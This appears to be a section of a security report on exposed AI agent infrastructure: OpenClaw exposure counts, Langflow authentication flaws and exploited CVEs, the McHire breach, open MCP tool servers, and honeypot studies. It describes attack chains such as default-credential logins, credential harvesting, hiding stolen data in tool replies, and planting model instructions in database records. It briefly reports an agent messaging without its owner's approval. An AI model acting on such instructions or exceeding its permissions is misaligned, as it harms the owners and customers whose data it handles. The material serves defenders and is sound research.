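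In a July preview of the report, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses across 43 products, up from about 183,000 addresses in October 2025. The final totals are 9% lower for July and 10% lower for October, even though they include one more product. Censys must have changed how it counted, perhaps by tightening its fingerprints or removing false matches, because servers going offline after the preview couldn't have lowered the figure for October 2025.

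It did something similar with industrial control systems, excluding some hosts in August after deciding they were probably not real devices. There is no comparable explanation for the AI figures, so the reason remains a guess. The final totals are the better ones to cite, though the choice barely affects the growth rate, which is 61% using the preview's figures.

### The OpenClaw counts

The OpenClaw totals that circulated in 2026, several of them through news outlets and blogs, come from two scanning companies, Censys and SecurityScorecard. *Более 220 000 инстансов OpenClaw доступны через интернет* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, recorded how the count on SecurityScorecard's live dashboard rose over a week. CyberDesserts (2026) ran its own search of Censys's data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

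| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Method | Count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Page title, two older names only | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Page title | 24,034 | Techzine |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icon | 40,214 | Techzine |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Live dashboard | 135,000 | Xakep |
| 16 February | SecurityScorecard | Live dashboard | Over 220,000 | Xakep |
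| 31 March | Censys | Product label, on four ports | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | Censys | Exposed control panels | 85,478 | Help Net Security |
| July | Censys | Exposed control panels | Over 54,000 | Sabin |

Part of the rise in January and February was real growth. Censys counted two panels on 11 January, and its count rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of the month.

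The count also depends on the fingerprint used in the search. For its first count, Censys searched for the titles "Clawdbot" and "Moltbot" but left out "OpenClaw", the product's new name. In SecurityScorecard's data, 22% of the panels had it. If the same proportion had applied on 31 January, including the new name would have raised the Censys count to about 28,000. SecurityScorecard's search by title found 24,034, so the two companies' counts were not far apart when they used similar methods. Later in the same investigation, SecurityScorecard searched by icon and found 40,214, so that total reflects both growth and a change of method.

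Scanners also differ in what they count as one agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the 40,214 instances were on 28,663 addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. Techzine adds that only 23,505 had an active control panel. Depending on the definition, the same scan could give a count of about 24,000, 29,000 or 40,000 exposed agents.

The dashboard totals are the hardest to interpret. An increase from 40,214 to 135,000 around the time of publication, and to 220,000 a week later, would be extraordinary growth even for a product this popular. It is unclear whether SecurityScorecard's dashboard keeps counting instances after they go offline. If it does, the total could rise this much without that many instances being exposed at once. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how many agents were reachable on any given day.

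### Whether exposure halved by March

CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March, and suggested that publicity had led owners to secure their agents. The first number is from SecurityScorecard's dashboard and the second is from Censys. CyberDesserts argues that the two are comparable because both companies fingerprint the application and their totals are of the same order of magnitude. But totals of the same order of magnitude can still differ by a factor of two, so this isn't enough to show that exposure halved.

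CyberDesserts also measures the fall from the wrong starting point. It treats 135,000 as the peak, but the same dashboard had passed 220,000 by 16 February. Measured from 220,000, the fall would be 71%, but that figure would still compare counts from two scanners.

The Censys counts alone rise instead, from 21,639 on 31 January to 63,070 on 31 March and 85,478 on 7 April. The first count was too low because it omitted the new name, but even from the corrected figure of 28,000, exposure more than doubled by the end of March. The apparent 36% jump in the following week is probably due partly to CyberDesserts' search, which covered only four ports and would miss a panel behind a proxy on the normal web port.

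Censys reported 85,478 exposed panels in April and about 54,000 in July, a drop of 37%. If it counted panels the same way on both dates, this is the best available evidence that fewer were exposed. It doesn't show how many owners secured their agents, because others may have lost interest and switched them off. CyberDesserts rightly warns that closing a port removes an agent from the count without changing what the agent can do.

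### The share of panels open to attack

Reports in February often stated that 63% of exposed OpenClaw deployments were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine gives this figure next to 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the machine. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* combines the two and reports that about 63% appear vulnerable to remote code execution.

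The 12,812 figure doesn't match the 63%. It is 32% of the 40,214 instances, 45% of the 28,663 addresses and 55% of the 23,505 active panels. The 63% may include other kinds of vulnerability, but *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* found no way to verify it. SecurityScorecard soon reported that it had flagged 35.4% of deployments as vulnerable. That percentage is probably based on the 15,200 in the title of HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, since 15,200 is 35.4% of about 42,900, slightly more than the earlier total.

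SecurityScorecard's own counts therefore support a figure of about a third, though the share running outdated software could be much higher. Techzine reports that OpenClaw fixed the three flaws on 29 January and that most exposed instances were running older versions. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the panels still had one of the two earlier product names.

However, attackers cannot always break into an outdated version directly. The best-known of the three flaws works only if the owner opens a malicious link, although TechRadar describes attackers taking over machines without any action by the user. Another flaw is in OpenClaw's Mac app, which an exposed server may not use.

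## Missing logins and default passwords

Once a stranger can reach an agent, the login is usually the next obstacle. Logins fail in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

### Four ways a login fails

Some programs, including Ollama and the shop's tool server, have no login and no setting that adds one. The owner has to put something in front of the program to check callers, or stop strangers from reaching it.

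Other programs have a login that is off by default. Langflow, a popular tool for building agents, shipped this way for years. The owner can turn the login on with a single setting, but has to know about the setting, and the program works fine without a login.

Default credentials, which are the same in every copy of a product, cause a third kind of failure. The login page looks normal and rejects wrong guesses, but anyone who has read the manual can log in.

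Finally, a forgotten account can still have a weak password. Suppose the shop's control panel requires a long random password, but the contractor who installed it also created an account named "test" with the password "test". Better product defaults wouldn't have prevented this, because the contractor chose that password.

Internet scans mostly detect the first two failures. To find a default or weak password, a researcher would have to try it on someone else's system, which may be illegal. Counts of servers without a login, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, therefore leave out servers whose login accepts a widely known password.

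### Why developers leave the login off

Many of these tools start out on one person's laptop, where a login protects little and slows down getting started. By the time people run them on servers, many existing setups depend on not having to log in. Langflow's older documentation describes automatic login as keeping the behavior of versions before 0.5. In version 1.5, the developers added an option to require authentication from programs that call Langflow, but left it off by default so that users would not have to change existing workflows.

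Default passwords persist partly because several people need access during installation. Temi Adebambo, a security executive at Microsoft Gaming and former consultant, explains in *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* (Communications of the ACM) that consultants keep the default so the whole team can follow the standard instructions. They expect the customer to change it at handover. Adam Pilton of Heimdal Security adds that the supplier and the customer often each assume the other will change the password.

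Temporary demonstrations are another cause. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that teams put agent-building tools on public addresses to show a workflow to a colleague or client, and that afterwards nobody was responsible for updating them.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source tool, owned by IBM, for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. It stores keys for the services those agents use, and it can run code. When automatic login was on, anyone who opened Langflow was logged in as a superuser with full administrative rights.

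IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 2 July describes a flaw in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that let any caller who could reach Langflow request a token without giving a name or password. The token carried superuser rights and lasted 365 days. IBM rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Langflow also accepted requests from other websites by default, so a malicious page might have been able to collect a token through a Langflow user's browser. This may have put installations at risk even if strangers could not reach them directly.

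Automatic login also made other flaws worse. Another IBM *Security Bulletin* (2026) from the same day covers a function that checks whether Python code is valid. To do so, Langflow executed the function definitions in the code. Python runs some parts of a definition immediately, such as default values, so a caller could hide commands there. With a working login, only account holders could have exploited this, but automatic login gave every caller the necessary token, so a stranger could take over the whole machine. IBM describes the same combination in a bulletin on Langflow's Python interpreter component.

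An owner who noticed the problem and switched automatic login off could still be exposed. The advisory *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, from the security company Horizon3.ai, explains how this happened in versions up to 1.10.1:

1. Langflow starts with automatic login on and creates a superuser account. Its username and password are both the product's name, as Langflow's *API keys* page used to tell every reader.
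2. Somebody uses Langflow, and the automatic login records the time on that account.
3. The owner switches automatic login off. Langflow should now remove the built-in account, but it leaves the account in place if it has a recorded login time.
4. The login page appears, and it accepts the default password.

The check in step 3 was presumably meant to avoid deleting an account that somebody relied on. It also made the flaw hard to notice, because a tester who installed a fresh copy and switched automatic login off before using it would have seen the account disappear as intended. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 14 July adds that Langflow enforced the built-in credentials at startup even if the operator had configured others.

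### What the repair cost

The developers needed several releases to fix these problems. IBM lists the automatic login as fixed in version 1.10.1 and the built-in password as fixed in 1.10.2. Version 1.11, which Langflow (2026) announced on 22 July, removed the shared password. Langflow did not require a login by default in its official packages until version 1.13, and the release notes list this as a breaking change.

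Horizon3.ai's advisory indicates that 1.10.1 still shipped with automatic login on, so the July fix must have been narrower than a change of default. Langflow's current documentation page, *API keys and authentication*, still warns that automatic login lets anyone who can reach the server act as superuser. Anyone running a version before 1.13 should therefore turn it off. Anyone upgrading to 1.13 should check that it is off, because an old configuration file that turns automatic login on overrides the new default.

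The same page shows why developers put off this kind of change. Automatic login had given many accounts a generated password that their users never saw. A user who upgrades without setting a new one can't sign in to the account that owns their workflows. To recover, they have to restrict the server to local access, then turn automatic login back on just long enough to set a password. Some shared files also need moving, and one command for creating keys no longer works.

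Turning off automatic login doesn't cancel tokens that Langflow has already issued. An intruder who obtained a 365-day token in June 2026 could use it until June 2027, unless the owner replaces the key that signs the tokens.

### The Langflow flaws that attackers used

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had used before 2026. By August 2026 it had added eleven more, according to Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a similar list, which tells federal agencies what to repair and by when. The table gives the date on which each organization listed the flaw as exploited. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue and begins with the year in which somebody reserved it.)

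| Flaw | Cause and effect | VulnCheck, 2026 | CISA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow accepts requests from other websites, so a malicious page can act through a user's browser | 23 January | 21 May |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Langflow loads functions from a source the attacker controls, which lets the attacker run code | 14 February | 21 July |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A feature for public workflows runs code supplied by any caller | 19 March | 25 March |
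| CVE-2026-21445 | A critical function doesn't check for a login, so strangers can use it | 9 April | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-5027 | The upload function doesn't check file names, so a caller can write files anywhere on the server | 8 June | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Langflow evaluates text from the caller as code | 24 June | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Langflow trusts an identifier chosen by the caller, who can use it to get around permissions | 26 June | 7 July |
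| CVE-2024-37014 | A caller can insert code, which Langflow runs | 1 August | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gives any caller a token, and the code checker then runs the caller's code | 4 August | 4 August |
| CVE-2026-55450 | Langflow reveals sensitive information to callers who have no right to it | 9 August | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-33497 | The profile-picture function returns other files, including the key that signs login tokens | 11 August | Not listed |

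Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September. This flaw also lets strangers run code. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical code-execution flaw in October.

The March flaw has the best-documented timeline. The public advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the cloud-security company Sysdig put honeypots online within hours (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). The first attack reached them at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published ready-made attack code, so the attackers had apparently worked from the advisory. The first attackers only checked whether the flaw was present. Within 25 hours of the advisory, a more capable attacker was copying the settings where Langflow owners typically keep database passwords and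 cloud keys.

The first attackers took at most 20 hours, and possibly less, because Sysdig could only record attacks on its own honeypots. Sysdig puts the median time for organizations to install a patch at about 20 days. CISA listed the flaw a week after the first attack and gave federal agencies until 8 April to address it, according to GCVE's copy of the entry. An agency that met the deadline on the last day would have been open to attack for three weeks.

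Attackers took longer to exploit other flaws. IBM published CVE-2026-9198, a flaw in Langflow, on 2 July. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that CISA added it to the list on 4 August after finding evidence of attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warned that the flaw could give strangers full control of default installations.

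Attackers can exploit a flaw before it is listed as exploited. The security company Tenable disclosed CVE-2026-5027 in late March, according to The Hacker News (2026), and VulnCheck listed it as exploited on 8 June. But VulnCheck's own honeypot log shows an intruder using it to get a command line on 20 May, eight days after the honeypot went online with automatic login enabled. VulnCheck seems to have investigated only on 8 June.

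According to The Stack, Censys counted about 7,000 exposed Langflow instances in June. Reiter and colleagues found only hundreds of active hosts that were still vulnerable. The figures are compatible because the Censys count includes updated and protected installations. VulnCheck also recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws, but all were on its own honeypots, so this count measures attacker activity, not the number of victims.

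A working login would have stopped only some of these attacks. It would have broken the chain in CVE-2026-9198, and Sherlock argues that the missing login also let strangers exploit the upload flaw with a single request. But the March flaw is in a feature designed for visitors without an account, and CVE-2026-21445 is in a function that never checks for a login. CVE-2026-33497 can defeat the login, because an intruder with the signing key can make valid tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 addresses sending matching requests between 19 and 31 August, even though version 1.7.1 had fixed the flaw. Anyone running Langflow therefore needs both a login and a barrier between the program and the public internet, as its documentation recommends.

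### McHire's forgotten test account

McHire is the hiring platform that most McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants talk to a chatbot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it. They first tried prompt injection without success, because the chatbot seemed to be limited to a set of fixed replies.

They got in through the staff login instead. Carroll's own account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh, describes a sign-in page that directed McDonald's users to the company's central login but also had a small link for Paradox.ai's team. The researchers entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant. All of its employees worked for Paradox.ai, so the researchers had not yet reached any real applicant's data.

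A second flaw exposed applicants' personal data. The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant and saw that the site requested their application by its number, which was about 64,185,742. When they tried a lower number, the site returned a real applicant's name and contact details. The server checked that they were logged in but not whether their account was allowed to see that record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference. The records also contained tokens for logging in as the applicant.

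The password gave access only to a restaurant with no customers, but the missing permission check would have let anyone with an ordinary McHire account, such as a franchise manager, read other restaurants' applications. Together, the two flaws let an outsider read them. Fixing either flaw would have stopped Carroll and Curry, but fixing only the password would have left the applications open to every account holder.

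Carroll and Curry put the number of affected applicants at more than 64 million. This figure appears to come from the record number, so it estimates how many records existed, and one person can have several. In its reply, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai says the records were chat interactions and that most contained no candidate's personal information. If so, fewer than 32 million did. Five of the seven records the researchers retrieved contained personal data, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Paradox.ai also reports that its records show nobody else accessed the account, and that no Social Security numbers were exposed.

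Carroll and Curry reported the flaws at 5:46 pm on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had fixed everything.

Paradox.ai said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it had never applied its newer, stricter password standards to the account. Its penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired testers) had also missed the flaw in the record requests. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that in February 2019 the company announced it had passed two demanding security audits. Paradox.ai told Krebs that its contractors were not held to its internal standards at the time. The password problem went beyond the test account. Krebs found stolen data showing that one of the company's developers had once used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers.

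There is no evidence that Paradox.ai gave every customer the same password, although news coverage often describes 123456 as a default. Requiring a unique password in each new installation therefore might not have helped, but a yearly review that disabled unused accounts would have.

### How common the problem is

The security company Intruder looked for these failures across AI software in general and described the results in an article for The Hacker News. It used public certificate logs to collect just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. Many had no authentication, and Intruder found from the source code that many of the projects don't enable it by default. It also installed some of the software in a laboratory and found products that put new users straight into an administrator account, and setup examples with fixed passwords that owners are likely to copy.

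Intruder found more than 90 exposed installations of agent-management tools in government, marketing, finance and other sectors. In one, built with Flowise, visitors could see a list of stored credentials but not their values, though they could still have used the tools connected to those credentials. Intruder also sent a one-word greeting to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered.

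Intruder concludes in the article that AI infrastructure was less secure than any other software it had investigated. It gives no figures for other software and doesn't report what share of the million services overall had no login. It also sells exposure scanning, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The observations about product defaults are more useful than the ranking because anyone can check them in the source code.

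Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, approached the question through complaints about OpenClaw. They used two language models to filter more than 25,000 Reddit posts, reviewed the candidates by hand, and kept 162 that described a specific security concern. They added 180 reports from OpenClaw's public list of issues. Two people sorted the problems in each report into standard categories, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 521 weaknesses:

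| Category | Weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access, including logins and permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection, including prompt injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including untrusted add-ons | 61 | 11.7% |
| Handling of passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network settings | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources, such as runaway costs | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

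Access problems are the largest category, at 35.3%, but that figure does not measure how many OpenClaw installations lack a login. The category also includes agents that exceed their permissions, such as one that sent Discord and Instagram messages without its owner's approval. Akhond and colleagues treat the reports as concerns and did not confirm that attackers could exploit the reported problems. Some posts also repeat news stories, including one about 900 exposed control panels, so a well-publicized problem can appear more than once. OpenClaw requires a login by default, so many of the access complaints are probably about permissions and configuration.

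### A secret for each installation

Developers can prevent most of these failures at installation. A safe first start would work like this:

1. The program generates a long random secret, stores it in a file that only the owner's account can read, and shows it to the owner once.
2. Before opening a port, it checks that a secret exists and isn't a known default or an example from the manual.
3. If the check fails, the program stops with an error message that explains what to do.

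A randomly generated secret also prevents guessing. An attacker who could try 100 passwords per second would get through all 10 million seven-digit passwords in about 28 hours. A secret of 32 random bytes has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try.

OpenClaw's startup check covers only non-loopback addresses, so it can miss a control panel behind a reverse proxy. Langflow's current rule applies whatever the address. When automatic login is off, Langflow won't start until the owner has set a superuser password. This is safer, but it relies on the owner to choose a good password, because the old default is the only one Langflow is documented to reject.

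Generated secrets cause some problems. An owner who replaces a container can lose the secret unless it is on permanent storage, and copies of a program that share the work need the same secret. Langflow owners were locked out because the program generated a password without showing it to them. Generating secrets also doesn't remove old accounts, so owners still have to review those themselves. These problems seem small for an agent that controls a mailbox or a customer database, and multi-factor authentication would add protection if the secret leaked.

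### Laws on default passwords

Existing bans on default passwords mostly cover devices. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has required passwords on consumer connectable products to be unique to each product or chosen by the user. California has had a similar rule since 2020 for connected devices that people can log in to from outside their local network. Neither law generally covers agent software that somebody downloads and runs on a rented server, though they could cover an agent preinstalled on a consumer device.

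The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also covers software. It requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorized access, and its main obligations are due to apply from December 2027. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, so whether the Act covers many self-hosted agents will depend on whether a company makes money from them.

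## What intruders can do with an agent's database and mailbox

A stranger who gets past the login, or finds that there isn't one, can use the credentials that the agent stores. In the shop, the tool server has the database password and the mailbox credentials, so a stranger who can call it can use the database and the mailbox without having those credentials.

### Borrowed credentials

Suppose the shop's tool server is open to the internet on port 8000 and a stranger asks it for a customer's record.

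1. The tool server accepts the call without establishing who is making it.
2. It logs in to the database with its own stored password.
3. The database confirms that the password is correct and that this account may read customer records.
4. The database sends the record to the tool server, which returns it to the stranger.

Both checks in step 3 work as intended, but they establish only that the request comes from the tool server, not who asked the tool server to make it. The database logs the usual account connecting from the usual machine. The stranger's address appears only in the logs of the tool server or of a proxy in front of it, if the owner keeps any.

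Changing the database password doesn't help, because the stranger never needed to know it. The owner would have to give the tool server the new password, and the stranger's next call would then work as before.

TrendAI's *MCP Security* traces the problem to tool servers that use one credential for everybody. Such a server can't tell users apart, so every caller gets the same access. That access is usually broad because the credential has to cover whatever any legitimate user might need. TrendAI found 492 tool servers with neither a login nor encryption. Together they offered 1,402 tools, more than 90% of which gave direct read access to the data behind them.

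This kind of intrusion rarely sets off an alarm. As Wiz points out, it produces no failed logins or run of refused requests, the usual signs of an attempted break-in. The volume of requests could still reveal an intruder if someone monitors it. For example, an agent that normally looks up 200 customers a day would stand out if it fetched 50,000 in a few minutes.

Keeping the database off the internet doesn't prevent the theft either. The shop's database accepts connections only from the tool server, but the stranger's query comes from that server.

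### Copying customer records

The time an intruder needs to copy a database depends mainly on how many records the tool server returns per call. For the shop's 50,000 customers, it would work out like this:

| What the lookup function accepts | Records per call | Calls needed | Time at one call per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page number, with 100 customers on each page | 100 | 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
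| One customer number | 1 | 50,000 | 13 hours 53 minutes |
| Any SQL query, with no limit on the result | 50,000 | 1 | A single call |

One call per second is slow for a program. At ten per second, the 500 calls would take 50 seconds. If each record were 500 bytes, all 50,000 would total 25 megabytes, about the size of a handful of phone photos.

Returning one record at a time protects the data only if an intruder can't guess the input. Sequential customer numbers are easy to guess, as the McHire researchers showed with job applications. Requiring the customer's email address instead would make bulk copying much harder, because the intruder would need to have the addresses already.

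The open customer system that Zhou and colleagues found, since catalogued as CVE-2025-61510, closely resembles the shop's. At 100 records per call, copying its 5,000 or so records would take about 50 calls. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of their sample, and most of the other servers in it were tests or demonstrations, so this case can't show how common such servers are.

In a 2026 study, Wiz found MCP in 80% of cloud environments. About one in six of those, or about 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one tool server. About 42% of the exposed servers returned real data, but only about 10% had a sensitive system behind them, so at least three quarters of those that returned real data did not lead to a sensitive system. Wiz doesn't report how many servers it examined, and it sells cloud security, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

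One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another gave access to a company's issue tracker, where a search returned 47 critical security problems, some involving keys written into code. An intruder could have used that list to plan attacks on the company's other systems. A third server, part of a business-reporting platform, let anonymous callers list all connected databases and run any query on them.

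The largest known case is Square Yards, an Indian real-estate platform. *Open House* (Pollock, 2026) describes how the security company UpGuard found the platform's copy of DBHub, a tool server for querying databases, open to the internet on 28 May 2026. The server gave access to 2,178 tables containing more than 650 gigabytes of data. One table of contacts had over 15.6 million rows, which would take about 43 hours to copy at the shop's rate of 100 rows per second.

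Other tables contained passport and national identity numbers for employees. Square Yards had hashed the bank account numbers in one table, replacing them with codes that are hard to reverse. But a second table of about the same size contained bank account numbers in plain text, so the hashing achieved little.

UpGuard looked only at samples of the oldest and newest records, and one person can appear in several tables, so the row counts don't show how many people were affected. It notified Square Yards on 29 May, and the data became inaccessible soon afterwards. There is no evidence that anyone else copied it.

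Sometimes the fault is in the tool server's code rather than in how the owner set it up. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found serious flaws in three that connect to databases. The Apache Pinot server lacked authentication, and its flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The Apache Doris server checked each user's login and validated queries but was still open to SQL injection, in which text that should be an ordinary input becomes part of the database command.

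### Altering and deleting records

Write and delete access was the second most common problem in Wiz's study, after access to sensitive data. Some servers listed functions for creating, changing or deleting customer records. Another server, connected to an identity-management system, listed functions for adding and deleting applications. Wiz didn't call any of these functions because that could have caused damage, so it can't confirm that they all worked.

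The shop's tool server can change a record but has no function for deleting one. An intruder could still erase a record's contents by overwriting every field with blanks. At one record per second, this would take nearly 14 hours for all 50,000 customers, so the shop might notice before the intruder finished.

Smaller changes could do more harm because they are harder to notice. An intruder could change a customer's delivery address just before a parcel goes out, or replace the customer's email address with their own to receive the shop's messages. A shop that lost all its records would notice at once and could restore a backup. But if it took a month to find a few false addresses, the recent backups would contain them too, and restoring an older one would undo a month of legitimate changes.

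An intruder could also write instructions for the model into a customer's record, to take effect when the agent next reads it.

Attackers alter records in bulk when they can. Korablev (2026), in *Incident Review*, describes a 26 February 2026 attack on the database of 21st.dev, a platform for software developers. An automated script used a publicly available key to request the name of every table and column, then defaced records across the database. No agent was involved, but an open tool server makes it just as easy to find out what is available, because it gives callers a list of what it can do.

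Attackers have also exploited a tool server that could change settings. nginx-ui is a web interface for managing nginx, the proxy from the earlier example. Its developers added MCP support and required a login to open a connection, but forgot to require one at the separate address that handles tool calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild*, this left 12 tools open to anyone who could reach that address. Seven of them could do damage, for example by changing the configuration to let an attacker intercept all traffic through the server.

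If the shop managed its proxy this way, an intruder could have read staff passwords as they passed through it. The developers fixed the flaw within a day by adding 27 characters of code. VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited, but Infosecurity Magazine names no victims and reports no stolen data.

### Reading email and impersonating the owner

In the Censys census, email tools were much rarer than database tools on exposed servers. But many personal assistants also manage email, and Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reports that their owners often set them up hastily on rented servers.

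The best-documented exposure of email happened through a database. *Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) describes a private equity firm with about $4 billion under management that connected an open tool server to its data warehouse. Anyone could read 8,385 tables. One contained 9,767 raw emails and another had 80,935 rows of email attachments, apparently stored there for an AI tool the firm had built. Strangers could have read these messages without breaking into the firm's mail system.

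The same warehouse contained administrator credentials for services including Amazon Web Services, Azure and Cloudflare. An intruder could have used them to get into the firm's other systems even after the firm closed the tool server. UpGuard warned the firm on Friday 20 March 2026, but the data was still accessible on Monday. It became inaccessible later that day, after UpGuard wrote to two employees at their personal addresses. As with Square Yards, there is no evidence of theft.

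An intruder who can send email can impersonate the owner convincingly. A message sent through the shop's tool server comes from the shop's real account, so it passes the checks that mail providers use to detect forged senders. The intruder could also reply within an existing conversation. A customer who has been waiting a week for a refund would probably not suspect a request for a card number sent from the shop's own address.

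At the private equity firm, the tables listed the contacts, latest interaction and sums involved for individual deals. An outsider could have used these details to write a believable payment request, but would have had to send it from another account because the server gave UpGuard only read access. Wiz found a team-management platform with a tool for sending a text or email to a group, but did not try the tool.

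### Password resets

Many services let users reset a password through a link sent by email, so control of a mailbox can lead to control of other accounts. With the shop's support mailbox, it would happen like this:

1. The intruder reads the mailbox and finds invoices and notices from services where the shop has registered this address.
2. On the login page of one of these services, the intruder requests a password reset for the shop's account.
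3. The service emails a link to the support mailbox.
4. The intruder has the tool server fetch the new message, opens the link and chooses a new password.

Losing the shop's account with its domain registrar would probably do the most damage, because whoever controls that account can redirect the shop's website and all its email.

A second login factor usually prevents the takeover, unless that factor is a code sent to the same mailbox. The shop's staff might also notice the reset message, since the tool server has no function for deleting email. The owner can identify the accounts at risk by searching the mailbox for old welcome messages and password resets, then move the important ones to an address that the agent can't read.

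Customers' accounts are safer, because their password reset links go to their own mailboxes. But if the shop's website uses the same customer database for logins, an intruder with access to the database alone could change a customer's email address and then request a reset link.

The clearest case of stolen email involved a malicious tool server. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that the developer of postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, added a line of code that secretly copied every message, including password resets and invoices, to an outside address. People were downloading the software about 1,500 times a week. Blocking strangers from the tool server would not have prevented the theft, because the owners had installed the malicious code themselves.

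### What attackers look for

Two honeypots that imitated AI software in 2026 show what strangers do when they find such software. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, which imitates the model server Ollama. Four copies ran for 84 days, two on a university network and two on rented cloud servers, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

| What the caller wanted | Interactions | Share |
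|---|---|---|
| Find out which software and models the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Run a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the activity was therefore discovery, some of it by legitimate research scanners. The total is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one address sent 63,690 requests, 22% of the total. Even the callers who ran a model mostly gave it trivial tasks. More than half of their requests were for simple arithmetic, presumably to check that the model worked.

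A much smaller number of callers tried to steal credentials or take over the machine. In 55 download requests, the caller replaced the model's name with a path to a file, such as one containing cloud credentials or private keys. Ten more pointed to internal addresses, including one where cloud servers can obtain temporary credentials. These 65 requests made up about 0.02% of all interactions. Other callers tried to install cryptocurrency miners or change a model's instructions to include a message asking for bitcoin. Some offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to see whether it would act as an agent.

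Ollure has no database or mailbox, so it can't show what these callers would have done with customer records. But a caller who steals a server's cloud credentials may be able to reach a database elsewhere in the same account.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their honeypot, InferD, on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request.

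The most serious attempt came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests in total and targeted InferD's imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from many companies. LiteLLM has a feature for testing the connection to a tool server. For a local tool server, the feature starts whatever program the caller specifies, so a stranger who can use it can run their own code.

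Each of the 601 requests carried a program for collecting credentials. It would have worked through the machine in this order:

1. It searches the settings of every running program for about 80 named credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and Stripe.
2. It reads LiteLLM's configuration file and the folders where containers usually keep secrets.
3. It searches for text in the format of a known type of key, in case the owner has stored one under an unusual name.
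4. It obtains the machine's temporary cloud credentials and uses them to open the owner's online stores of passwords and keys.

A second version appeared three days after the first and could also search Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, so someone was evidently still developing the program. All three addresses used the same unusual software identifier, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single attacker.

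Nothing was stolen, because InferD answers every request with a prepared response and never runs the code it receives. Nobody tried to use the decoy credentials that Hammouchi and Lenzini had planted. They treat the deployment as a test of the honeypot and make no claims about how common such attacks are.

### Theft inside a normal reply

The program that InferD captured would have sent back stolen credentials in an unusual way, by putting them in the description of an invented tool and returning that tool in an ordinary list of tools. Malware often opens a new connection to a server that the attacker controls, which a firewall can block or report.

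Suppose the shop's firewall let the tool server open connections only to the database and the email provider. That rule would stop a program from uploading passwords anywhere else, but not this method, because the reply travels over the connection the caller opened. If the firewall blocked replies too, the tool server would stop working.

An intruder can copy customer records the same way. Each of the 500 calls returns a normal reply with 100 customers, and the tool server never contacts an unfamiliar address.

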